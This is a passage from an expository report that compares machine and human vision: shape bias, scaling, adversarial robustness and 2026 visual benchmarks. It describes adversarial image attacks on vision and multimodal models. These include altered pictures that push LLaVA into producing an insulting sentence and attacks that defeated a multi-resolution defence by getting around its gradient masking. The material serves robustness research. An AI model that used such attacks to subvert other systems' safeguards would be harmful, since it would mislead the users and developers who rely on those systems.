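Geirhos and colleagues found that on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, the more accurate models also made errors that were more like people's, and models with large training sets did best. On the other 12 image collections, where the best models were more accurate than people, the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like. Averaged over all the collections, the gap between models and people remained substantial.

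On sketches, most of the models failed on the same images, even when they differed in architecture and objective. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same shortcuts, cues that work in the training data but not elsewhere. If so, training data should matter more than design. Consistent with this, two identical networks, one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other on stylised ones, shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same photographs. On this account, a more flexible architecture would not help much, because it can learn the shortcuts too. A superintelligent system that had learned to see from collections like today's might start with similar shortcuts, but it would have other ways to discover that they fail.

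Error consistency becomes less useful as accuracy rises. If a model makes no errors, both observed and expected agreement equal the person's accuracy, so the score is zero. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the best scores that any set of answers could achieve on these 17 collections. The highest possible score was 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and the limit fell towards zero as accuracy approached 100%. A superintelligent system could therefore score near zero because it was nearly always right. Researchers would find its blind spots more effectively by counting the images that nearly everyone gets right but the system gets wrong.

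Wolff and colleagues think the conflict is more fundamental, because a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't. That claim seems too strong, because a machine could be more accurate by using the same cues more reliably, and people in these experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

### The 22-billion-parameter transformer

ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, has a shape bias of 87%, compared with 20% to 30% for most earlier models. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that the model was first trained for about three passes through some 4 billion images, labelled partly by machine with 30,000 kinds of label, and then trained further on ImageNet.

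ViT-22B's shape bias is the best-known evidence that scale makes recognisers rely on shape, but one model can't show which kind of scale was responsible. Compared with the ResNet-50 of 2018, ViT-22B had more than 800 times as many parameters and was trained on about 3,000 times as many images. It was also a transformer, and its labels were far more varied. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could have raised its shape bias.

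On tests other than shape bias, the researchers compared ViT-22B with ViT-e, an earlier transformer with 4 billion parameters trained on the same images. On ImageNet, ViT-e reached 89.3% accuracy and ViT-22B reached 89.5%. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, ViT-e scored 71.5% and ViT-22B scored 74.3%. Extra size therefore helped somewhat with unfamiliar photographs when the data stayed the same. This makes it more plausible that size also affects shape bias, but these tests did not measure that effect.

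The team fine-tuned three versions of ViT-22B, for images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 224-pixel version was the most accurate on the altered images used by Geirhos and colleagues. The 384-pixel version had the highest shape bias and came closest to people's pattern of accuracy across the tests, while the 560-pixel version had the highest error consistency. This suggests that the measures don't all reflect a single human-like way of seeing, because one version would then probably have led on all of them. The benchmark's images are only 224 pixels wide, so they were presumably enlarged for the other two versions without gaining detail, and this was still enough to change the ranking.

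### Larger models that rely on shape no more than smaller ones

The CLIP family doesn't fit a simple trend with size. The version of CLIP that developers most often build into multimodal models has a shape bias of about 60%. Wolff and colleagues measured the same shape bias in a larger OpenCLIP network trained on about 2 billion images instead of 400 million. The two networks differ in other details of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, but it provides no evidence that more parameters and five times the data were enough to bring CLIP's shape bias closer to that of people.

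Patch size may hide or mimic an effect of scale. Larger CLIP models usually cut the picture into smaller patches, and Wolff and colleagues suggest that small patches may encourage a model to use fine texture. If a developer enlarges a model and shrinks its patches at the same time, the two effects could cancel out.

Developers often attach language models of several sizes to the same image encoder, which allows a partly controlled comparison. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* compares such multimodal models with their encoders on cue-conflict images. In the LLaVA-NeXT series, versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters had shape biases 0.2, 2.7 and 3.9 percentage points below their shared encoder's, though only the last difference was statistically significant. In the older LLaVA v1.5 series, the smaller version was 1.5 points above its encoder and the larger 4.2 points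 above. Enlarging the language model evidently has no consistent effect on shape bias.

Longer training may shift models from texture towards shape more reliably than larger size does. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) examined saved copies of one OpenCLIP model from before training to its 65th round. Its texture bias was strong early on, then declined steadily as the model became more accurate and less sensitive to noise. This fits the last row of Hermann and colleagues' results, where tripling training time raised shape bias by 7 points.

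As the CLIP model came to rely more on shape, its ratings of how badly a picture had been distorted became less like people's. They matched human ratings best near the start of training and worse later. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues conclude that a single process, a shift from low-level patterns towards more abstract features, produces all these changes. The evidence for a shared cause is thin, since they studied only one model and any quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated. But the divergence shows that a model can become more human-like by one measure without doing so by another.

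### Supervision and instructions in words

If captions help models rely on shape, language might help even without a huge collection of captioned images. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this with small networks and ordinary labelled photographs in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*. In their explicit method, an existing language model turns a written description of each category into a vector. Training then encourages the image network to treat two pictures as similar when the descriptions of their categories are similar. The implicit method passes the image network's output through a block from a language model, and this block stays fixed while the rest of the network learns.

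In Gowda and colleagues' tests on cue-conflict images, both methods made networks rely much more on shape. The explicit method also raised accuracy on a reduced ImageNet from 58.7% to 65.6%. A verbal description supplies information that a label lacks, for example that a cat is more like a dog than like a lorry, and this may make a network less likely to group objects by surface pattern. The networks were tiny by current standards, and it is not known whether models that already learn from billions of captions would also benefit.

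Users can also try to change what a trained multimodal model attends to by rewording the question. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a shape bias of 53% to 74% for most models choosing from a list of categories. The researchers tested prompts that asked for the "primary shape" in an image or for its texture, and had a second language model repeatedly write new prompts using the resulting scores as feedback. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Because the prompt search used the same images as the final test, these extremes may not carry over to new images.

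Models were easier to steer towards texture than towards shape, and no prompt made a model abandon its usual preference completely. Similarly, people told to name the texture in the 2018 study still had a shape bias of about 70%. A model with a 34-billion-parameter language component was no easier to steer than one with a 13-billion-parameter component.

The researchers looked for the stage at which one cue comes to dominate. The encoder's output contained information about both shape and texture, but the language model put almost all its confidence in one answer. In one model, shape and texture were the top two answers in only 17.7% of cases. Hermann and colleagues found something similar in convolutional networks, where the last layers discarded shape. In both cases the system had at least the information needed to detect the conflict between cues, but gave a confident answer that showed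 no sign of it.

The study covers models from 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Developers have since replaced these several times, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current systems. GPT-4V's results are also harder to interpret because it declined to answer about 10% of the questions.

### What a simple blur can do

Some of the most human-like scores came from image generators that Priyank Jaini and colleagues turned into recognisers in 2023. Such a recogniser adds noise to a picture, has the generator try to remove it once for each possible caption, and picks the caption that gives the best reconstruction. According to Wolff and colleagues' account, a recogniser based on Google's generator Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, higher than people's. Jaini and colleagues suggested that learning to generate images, or the noise used in that training, might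 be responsible. If so, that would support the idea that human vision also works partly by generating predictions of what it sees.

Wolff and colleagues noticed that the Imagen recogniser shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. They shrank the pictures they gave OpenCLIP in the same way, without retraining the model. They also tried a mild blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels within a few steps of it.

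| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 0.26 | 80% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

Shrinking the images accounts for 31 of the 39 points of shape bias that separate OpenCLIP from Imagen, so generative training may still contribute a little. With shrunken images, OpenCLIP also surpassed Imagen on error consistency. Blurring the images raised shape bias in almost every other model tested. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with blurred images, slightly more than the 78% that Jaini and colleagues obtained by retraining a ResNet-50 on noisy images.

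The human eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from a published measurement of how well people detect patterns of different fineness at such short exposures. Error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. They conclude that the blur works because it gives the model roughly the information that reached the visual cortex of the people in the experiment. With stronger blurring, shape bias kept rising but error consistency fell again, which fits this explanation.

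A filter can't teach a network anything about shape, so OpenCLIP must already have been able to recognise these shapes and relied on texture when the texture was sharp enough to see. A model's low shape bias may therefore mean only that it detects fine detail that people miss at a glance. A superintelligent system with excellent cameras might have that kind of texture bias, and the extra detail would make it more accurate on ordinary photographs.

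### What greater reliance on shape brings

Models that rely more on shape often do better on unfamiliar images, but shape bias and accuracy don't reliably rise together. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, adding colour distortion to the training images raised accuracy on sketches by 5.7 points and shape bias by only 6.3. The last two changes to training raised shape bias by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches did not improve and accuracy on stylised images levelled off. More varied training images may have raised both shape bias and accuracy, in which case shape bias would be more a result of good training than the reason it works.

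Comparing finished models can be misleading for the same reason. Among 16 strong ImageNet networks that Hermann and colleagues trained in the same way, the more accurate designs had a higher shape bias. But when they raised the shape bias of one design, its accuracy on ordinary photographs usually fell. A developer who saw the first pattern and raised a model's shape bias to improve its accuracy could therefore make it less accurate.

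Adversarial training raises shape bias but makes some other failures worse. Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks with the most adversarial training, which also had the highest shape bias of the five, were the most prone to errors when images had random noise or other ordinary damage. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%, although rotation doesn't change an object's shape. Blurring the images also reduced accuracy for OpenCLIP, which lost 6 points on the altered images as it reached a human level of shape bias.

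Greater reliance on shape also does not ensure resistance to deliberate attack. Gowda and colleagues attacked their language-guided networks with small calculated changes to images. Both explicit and implicit guidance had made networks rely more on shape, but only the network with explicit guidance did better than an ordinary one at every strength of attack. The network with implicit guidance did worse under weak attacks and better under strong ones. The attack took only ten steps per image, and a more thorough one might have changed the comparison.

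Texture is one of many cues that can mislead a recogniser. Gowda and colleagues trained networks on images in which waterbirds nearly always appear against water and landbirds against land. An ordinary network then correctly labelled only 12.5% of waterbirds pictured on land. With implicit language guidance the figure rose to 20.2%, and the remaining errors were apparently due to the scenery behind the birds.

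## Resistance to deliberate image changes in larger models and in people

Greater reliance on shape doesn't reliably make a network harder to attack, so researchers measure resistance to attack separately, as robust accuracy. Since 2020 the public leaderboard RobustBench has ranked networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, but by only 4/255 on ImageNet, so the figures for different collections aren't directly comparable.

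The table compares the most robust networks on the leaderboard with the best networks not trained to resist attack. The figures come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers 186 robust models.

| Images | Most robust network, under attack | Same network, ordinary images | Best ordinary network, ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
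| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues set all three robustness records in June 2024 with *MeanSparse*. They took adversarially trained networks and added a step that suppresses small fluctuations of each internal feature around its average. This weakens the effect of an attacker's changes but hardly affects the networks' answers on unaltered images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so other researchers may have done better since without submitting their results.

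Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The network that Madry and colleagues published in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44% under the leaderboard's tests. The record reached 66% by October 2020, about three years later, but took nearly four more years to rise another nine points.

Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that on ImageNet they scored 8.5 percentage points lower, on average, than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The trade-off theorem predicts such a drop in accuracy for some tasks, but the drop on ImageNet has been shrinking. Average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 62.6% for robust networks published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

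### How far more computing power helps

Christiano expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far this holds on CIFAR-10. They trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million more, in seven versions that varied in realism. During training, a ten-step attack searched for a harmful change to each image, so every training step took about nine times as much computation as usual.

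They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. The loss measures error on both ordinary and altered images. A larger network reduces the first term and more training images reduce the second, but neither reduces E. Less realistic training images raise B and E, so using more of them can't fully make up for their lower quality.

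The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to that amount raised to the power β/(α + β), which came to about 0.48. A developer with ten times the computing power would therefore get the lowest loss by making the network about three times as large and using about 3.3 times as many images.

Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. The previous record network of this type had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with only 79 million parameters by training on more images. With more computing power, they reached 73.71%, the record that Amini and colleagues later improved.

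However, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic training images. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the study's best network. This would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors of the time.

An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong. It is based on one family of networks and one collection of tiny pictures, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. A better method could shift the whole curve, and Amini and colleagues gained 1.6 points by modifying an already trained network. The estimate is still strong evidence that developers couldn't have reached human-level resistance just by enlarging the networks of 2024. A superintelligent system would need a more efficient method, which it might find.

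Scale seems to help more against weaker attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the success rate of attacks fell by 3.2% with ten times as much training data and by 13.4% with a tenfold increase in model size. Some models trained on carefully selected images, DINOv2 among them, resisted attacks better than others trained on much larger collections.

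But those attacks included random noise, masks over parts of the picture and changes of style, and did not use the networks' internal calculations. The 2025 comparison therefore mostly measured average-case performance. Sutton and colleagues' tests with random noise suggest that a model could improve steadily in that comparison without gaining any robust accuracy.

### How people did on the same altered images

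To find out why the curve stopped at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions, marking each answer as confident or not, and then labelled the originals.

They averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, about 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would also have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4, which also took the test, would have scored 85.31%.

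The people made so many errors partly because some of the pictures no longer showed what their labels said. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a faint change can turn an unclear animal into a different one. The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four observers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most observers chose the same wrong category as the network.

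When a changed image looks like something else even to people, a network's failure to recognise the original content is not a blind spot. A network that levelled off at 90% because of such images might therefore have no blind spot of this kind left. Today's networks are well short of that. Leaving out the invalid images raises the best network's score to 79.49% and people's to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

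The human score and the predicted limit for networks are both close to 90%, which Bartoldson and colleagues treat as support for the limit. The match could be a coincidence, because the human score comes from three people who worked on the project, judging pictures that one network failed on. An attack on a different network would have produced different pictures. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so, as the researchers note, the score doesn't show how well people would do if somebody attacked them directly.

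### A defence inspired by the eye

Developers could try to make networks process images more as people do, instead of making them larger. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, argue that ordinary training only partly teaches a machine to see as people do. A network learns from fixed grids of pixels with labels, whereas a person learns from a continuous stream of views that show the same object from different angles and distances and in different light. The two still agree on nearly all ordinary photographs, and even on noisy ones, so the differences in how they see are easy to miss.

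On this account, a standard test can show only that people and networks agree in most cases. An attacker searches for the cases where they disagree, which can be rare yet close to ordinary inputs, like the errors in the task with two spheres. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore consider better agreement with human vision a more promising goal than adversarial training, which they call a brute-force method.

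Networks that undergo adversarial training must have learned something general about resisting small changes, because their robust accuracies on the leaderboard come from test images they never saw in training. The common complaint that adversarial training corrects wrong answers one at a time, and that there are far too many to correct, is therefore too harsh.

One of the two ideas in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own defence comes from the way human eyes constantly make tiny movements and see most of a scene blurred. They gave a network four copies of each picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and added random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. A faint, finely detailed pattern largely disappears when a picture shrinks to 4 pixels across, so an attacker needs changes that also work at a coarse scale, which people are more likely to notice.

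The other idea uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on each layer of a 152-layer network to predict the image's label. When they altered a picture of a dog so that the network's final answer was "car", the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted "dog". Their defence therefore combines the predictions from many layers. To prevent one layer's very high scores from determining the result, it rescales the scores and then uses the third-highest score for each category instead of the highest or the average.

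They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without any adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records. However, the CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so chance alone could move the result by seven or eight points in either direction.

### What later attacks on the defence found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found the defence much less robust than claimed. Their attacks reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They tested the publicly released version, which has no adversarial training, on 100 images from each collection.

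Zhang and colleagues found that the defence mostly hid the gradient from the attacker, a weakness that OpenAI had described in 2017. The random noise and the voting rule made the network's error jump up and down as the image changed, which misdirected standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues calculated their image changes on a smoother version of the network, which averaged the layers' scores and the effects of the noise. Most of these changes also worked on the original network. It had therefore been giving wrong answers on images close to the originals, but AutoAttack had failed to find them.

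The first version of the re-evaluation, which put robust accuracy near zero, also contained an error. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) explained that each round of the attack started from the already altered image, so the changes added up over 20 rounds and could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and their figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version.

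Fort's own preliminary test, on a stronger version of the defence, gave a robust accuracy of just over 20% on CIFAR-100. Both sides' figures, 14% and 20%, are far below the original 48% but well above the zero of an ordinary network, so the design seems to provide some real resistance.

At a 2024 lecture, Fort showed the audience two altered pictures that still fooled the defence within the permitted limit, and a short list of possible answers. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. This is weak evidence, because there were only two pictures, Fort chose them, and the audience had few answers to pick from. But the pictures resemble the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study.

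Zhang and colleagues' results count against Fort and Lakshminarayanan's proposal that a model will be robust if the changes that fool it usually make sense to people. Attacks on the defence often produced recognisable features of the target category, yet the defence was still easy to fool, and some successful changes made no sense to people. If a superintelligent recogniser's failures made sense to people in a few demonstrations, that would be poor evidence that it had no stranger failures.

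### Whether longer reasoning helps

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can allow it more computing time for this. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported on whether extra time makes such models harder to fool. According to the summary of their results in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), longer reasoning brought the success rate of several text-only attacks close to zero.

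Extra reasoning helped much less with images. The OpenAI researchers tested a model called o1-v on photographs that another team had altered to fool Bard, an earlier chatbot from Google. The photographs misled o1-v 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. The other team hadn't designed the changes for o1-v, so an attacker with access to its internal calculations could probably have misled it more often.

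McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning could help only if a model's training had prepared it for images like the altered ones. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an openly available multimodal model. The first had no adversarial training, the second had some in its image encoder only, and the third had extensive adversarial training of both the encoder and the whole model. Under attack, the models' average scores on four standard tests were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

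In one experiment, the attacker altered a picture to make the model produce an insulting sentence. The researchers ran the attack with and without an instruction to describe the picture carefully and ignore any text in it. They measured how far the attacker was from success after 300 steps, so higher numbers meant a safer model.

- Without adversarial training, the attacker was at 2.0 when there was no instruction and succeeded completely when there was one.
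- With some adversarial training, the instruction made almost no difference (7.0 without it, 7.2 with it).
- With extensive adversarial training, the instruction raised the distance from 12.4 to 21.1.

These are averages of only two runs each, but McDonald and colleagues saw the same pattern when they let models reason for longer. Longer reasoning did little to help a version of the multimodal model InternVL on the photographs altered to fool Bard, but it helped considerably after the researchers retrained the model's image encoder to resist small changes. One photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning and four times in the original model's. The original model's reasoning concluded that the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

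The likely explanation is that the language model can't recover a snout by thinking for longer if the encoder's output contains no sign of one. The experiments therefore weaken the argument that a capable system could correct its own mistakes by thinking harder about a picture. They don't rule out that it could do so by retraining its encoder or taking another photograph.

Researchers have misled several generations of commercial multimodal models with altered images. Current models are probably vulnerable too, because no known defence works against every such alteration.

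### Altered images that mislead people

People are not completely immune either. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people photographs that had been altered to fool ordinary networks. Some of the changes misled people too, but only when the pictures appeared for less than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes can also influence the choices of people who have longer to look. This influence is much weaker than the effect on GoogLeNet, which confidently labelled an altered picture of a panda "gibbon".

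Gaziv and colleagues (2023) obtained stronger effects with high-resolution ImageNet photographs. They limited the total change across all the pixels (the L2 norm) instead of the largest change to any one pixel. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, people misidentified the pictures even though researchers often describe changes of that size as mostly unnoticeable, and extra time did not always help. People were easier to fool when the changes came from an attack on a network with adversarial training.

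Attacks on more robust networks work better on people because these networks rely less on non-robust features, so an attacker has to change features that people use too. For example, when McDonald and colleagues tried to make the most robust LLaVA model call a football a cube, the successful changes made the ball look box-shaped, whereas the changes that fooled the undefended model looked like noise and left the ball round.

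If this pattern continues, the images that fool very robust systems will increasingly fool people as well. Such systems would have fewer blind spots but could still be fooled by images that fool people.

Guo and colleagues (2022) measured how single neurons respond to altered pictures in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps the animals recognise objects. Small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph of a dog could make neurons respond as if it showed a pressure gauge. The neurons were about as sensitive to such changes as artificial neurons in a network with adversarial training, and perhaps slightly more sensitive.

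The experiment doesn't show that the monkeys saw a pressure gauge, because recognition depends on a great many neurons and misleading some of them may not change what the animal perceives. The changes may also work on only one animal, and to a person the altered photograph still looks like a dog. Still, the experiment is the best reason to doubt that brains have a resistance that artificial networks lack.

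### Whether human vision proves that robust vision is possible

The comparison between people and machines favours people, because nobody can calculate which image changes would most mislead a human brain, as an attacker can for a network. Researchers instead have to calculate the changes on a network and hope that they also work on people, and each person can look at only a few thousand pictures.

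The multi-resolution defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 48%, but fell to 14% when attackers had better information about its gradient. Attacks on people use even less information. The 90% and 96% that people scored on altered CIFAR-10 images are therefore upper limits on human robustness, and the true figures could be much lower.

Some researchers are confident that no tiny change to a picture of a cat could make a person see a rocket, even if the attacker knew everything about that person's brain. People do look at objects for longer, from several angles and with constant eye movements, and an attack would have to work despite all of this. But the monkey experiments suggest that small changes can mislead parts of the visual system, and nobody has been able to test a whole human brain in this way.

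Image changes that transfer easily between ordinary networks hardly affect people who have time to look, so an accurate recogniser can resist this common type of attack. If a superintelligent system were as resistant as people are, attackers who had to calculate their changes on other networks would seldom succeed.

It is less clear that any system can be both highly accurate and safe from an attacker who has a complete copy of it. No attacker has ever had such a copy of a person's visual system, but one might get a copy of a superintelligent system if its developer published its parameters or somebody stole them. People's resistance to altered images therefore does not guarantee that a superintelligent system would be safe from such an attacker.

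## How the newest multimodal systems do on simple visual tests

Multimodal models also fail on unaltered pictures. In 2026 researchers published several collections of visual questions that need no specialist knowledge. People answer almost all of them correctly, but the best models tested at the time did much worse. The same models do well on tests that look far harder, an unevenness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange". Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 92.8% on a set of university-level questions with pictures.

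### Tests that children can pass

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) contains 500 multiple-choice questions covering ten tasks, such as reading a clock face, fitting jigsaw pieces and following one line through a tangle. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95 out of 100. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 67 overall and did worst on visual tracking tasks, where it scored 48.

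*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a second test from the same month, with 388 questions based on textbooks and vision tests for children under 12. The questions are of 22 kinds, including matching an object to its shadow and counting the blocks in a stack. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. Counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden behind others, was among the hardest tasks for the models. The best model score on that task was 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

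Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with particular ages is rough, because that gap is four questions and all the children came from one school.

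### Tests that take more than a glance

People rarely answer a visual question from a single look. They move their eyes around the picture, form a guess and look again to check it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made of tasks that seem to require this. A program first draws a layout whose correct answer is known, such as a tangle of closed loops. An image generator then redraws it as a realistic photograph, so the loops become ropes lying on driftwood. The irregular shapes and positions make it hard to answer from a short description of the picture.

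ActiveVision has 17 tasks with five pictures each, or 85 questions. In July 2026 three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per question. GPT-5.5 answered nine questions correctly (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 answered three (3.5%). Chance could explain much of the six-question difference between the two models, but the difference between people and models is far too large to be explained that way. Five pictures are too few to measure performance on any one task.

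The wrong answers followed patterns. When counting, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the number grew. On three tasks that asked for an ordered list of everything along a path, the models usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none produced a complete, correct list in 18 runs of the test. On two tasks that asked which parts of a pair of pictures differed, GPT-5.5 reported no differences at its three highest reasoning settings, so it missed every real one.

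*HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, is much larger and covers newer models. Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 questions about everyday visual skills and kept a question only if three people had independently answered it correctly. Each model had three attempts at each question and got credit if any of them was right, so the scores overstate how often a single answer is correct. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6% overall, with 83.4% on questions about fine differences but only 27.5% on counting. One picture contained 106 rings of the same colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121.

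Some everyday judgements go beyond what a picture directly shows, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why somebody has stopped running after a bus. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people and 25 models 522 such questions about photographs and silent videos in October 2026. The people scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra, again the best model, scored 53.6%. Astra scored 6.6% without the photographs and videos, so most of its correct answers depended on them.

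### Failures that models share

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, where the model misjudged something visible, such as who a person was, which way an object faced, how large it was or whether it stood in front of another. Another 41% were wrong inferences about things the picture didn't show, and only 5% were errors of logic. The most common single cause, overlooking a decisive visual cue, was classed as a wrong inference and accounted for 21% of all failures. If those cases also count as perception errors, perception's share rises to nearly three-quarters. That is surprisingly high, because the researchers had rejected any question that a close-up of the picture would answer.

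The models also tended to fail in the same way. For the median question that at least five models got wrong, 80% of the failures had the same cause. The questions explain part of this agreement. If a question asks whether a sofa will go through a door, most wrong answers will involve a misjudged size, whatever is wrong with the model. Among questions about what objects can be used for or fitted into, size errors made up 62% of failures.

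HumanSightBench provides separate evidence, because it records which questions each model failed. In results from before what Su and colleagues call the GPT-6 Astra update, all eight models failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions on every attempt. It is unclear whether Astra was one of those eight. If the eight models in the final results had failed independently of one another, at their actual failure rates, they would have had only about 15 failed questions in common. Some overlap is expected because some questions are harder than others. But people had found all of these questions easy, so the models' difficulty came from something that did not trouble people. All eight models failed the same 62% of the counting questions.

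If all current models make the same mistake, a new model with a similar encoder and similar training data will probably make it too. This is weaker evidence about a superintelligent system, which might have a very different design. If the mistake has the same cause in every model, one improvement in training could also remove it from all developers' models within a short time.

### Whether larger models do better

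Wang and colleagues report that scores for Alibaba's openly available Qwen3-VL family rose from 34.3 at 4 billion parameters to 38.6 at 8 billion, then fell to 36.3 at 30 billion. They call this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and suggest that a more powerful language component reasons too much about simple perceptual tasks.

The decline is too small to support that explanation, because it amounts to about 12 questions in 500, which chance could easily produce. The 30-billion-parameter model may also use fewer parameters at a time than the 8-billion-parameter model, since the version of that size in a later comparison uses only 3 billion. The peak also did not reappear on BabyVision, where Chen and colleagues tested versions of the same family that reason before answering. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lowest there, at 13.1%, while the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter models scored 17.4%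 and 22.2%.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that making a model larger can make particular visual skills worse. The researchers gave 29,386 questions to 19 open models from four families, with between 1 billion and 241 billion parameters. They compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question, and counted a case of "inverse scaling" when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons.

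The cases were most frequent on BLINK, a test of visual perception that often involves several pictures at once. There the smaller model was ahead by that margin in 14.4% of comparisons. On jigsaw questions, Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion parameters and 60% with 30 billion. Ten thousand comparisons will produce some reversals by luck, and only about a third of the cases would pass an ordinary test of statistical significance. But some types of question produced reversals in three or four separate model families, which is less likely to be luck.

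Even so, larger models usually did better, leading in 74.8% of the comparisons. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one was ahead by five or more questions in just 9 of 666 comparisons. Inverse scaling therefore seems to be mostly a local dip between neighbouring sizes. Models in a family can also differ in their image encoders and training data, so a dip may have nothing to do with size.

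A different possibility is that some errors stay put however large the model becomes. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 open models on photographs shown at sizes from 224 pixels to 8K, the resolution of the sharpest television screens. They fitted the results to a formula of the same kind that Bartoldson and colleagues used for adversarial training:

share of wrong answers = e + A/N^α + B/R^β.

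N is the number of parameters in the language model and R is the number of vectors that represent the image. The constant e, like E in the earlier formula, is the error that remains however large N and R become.

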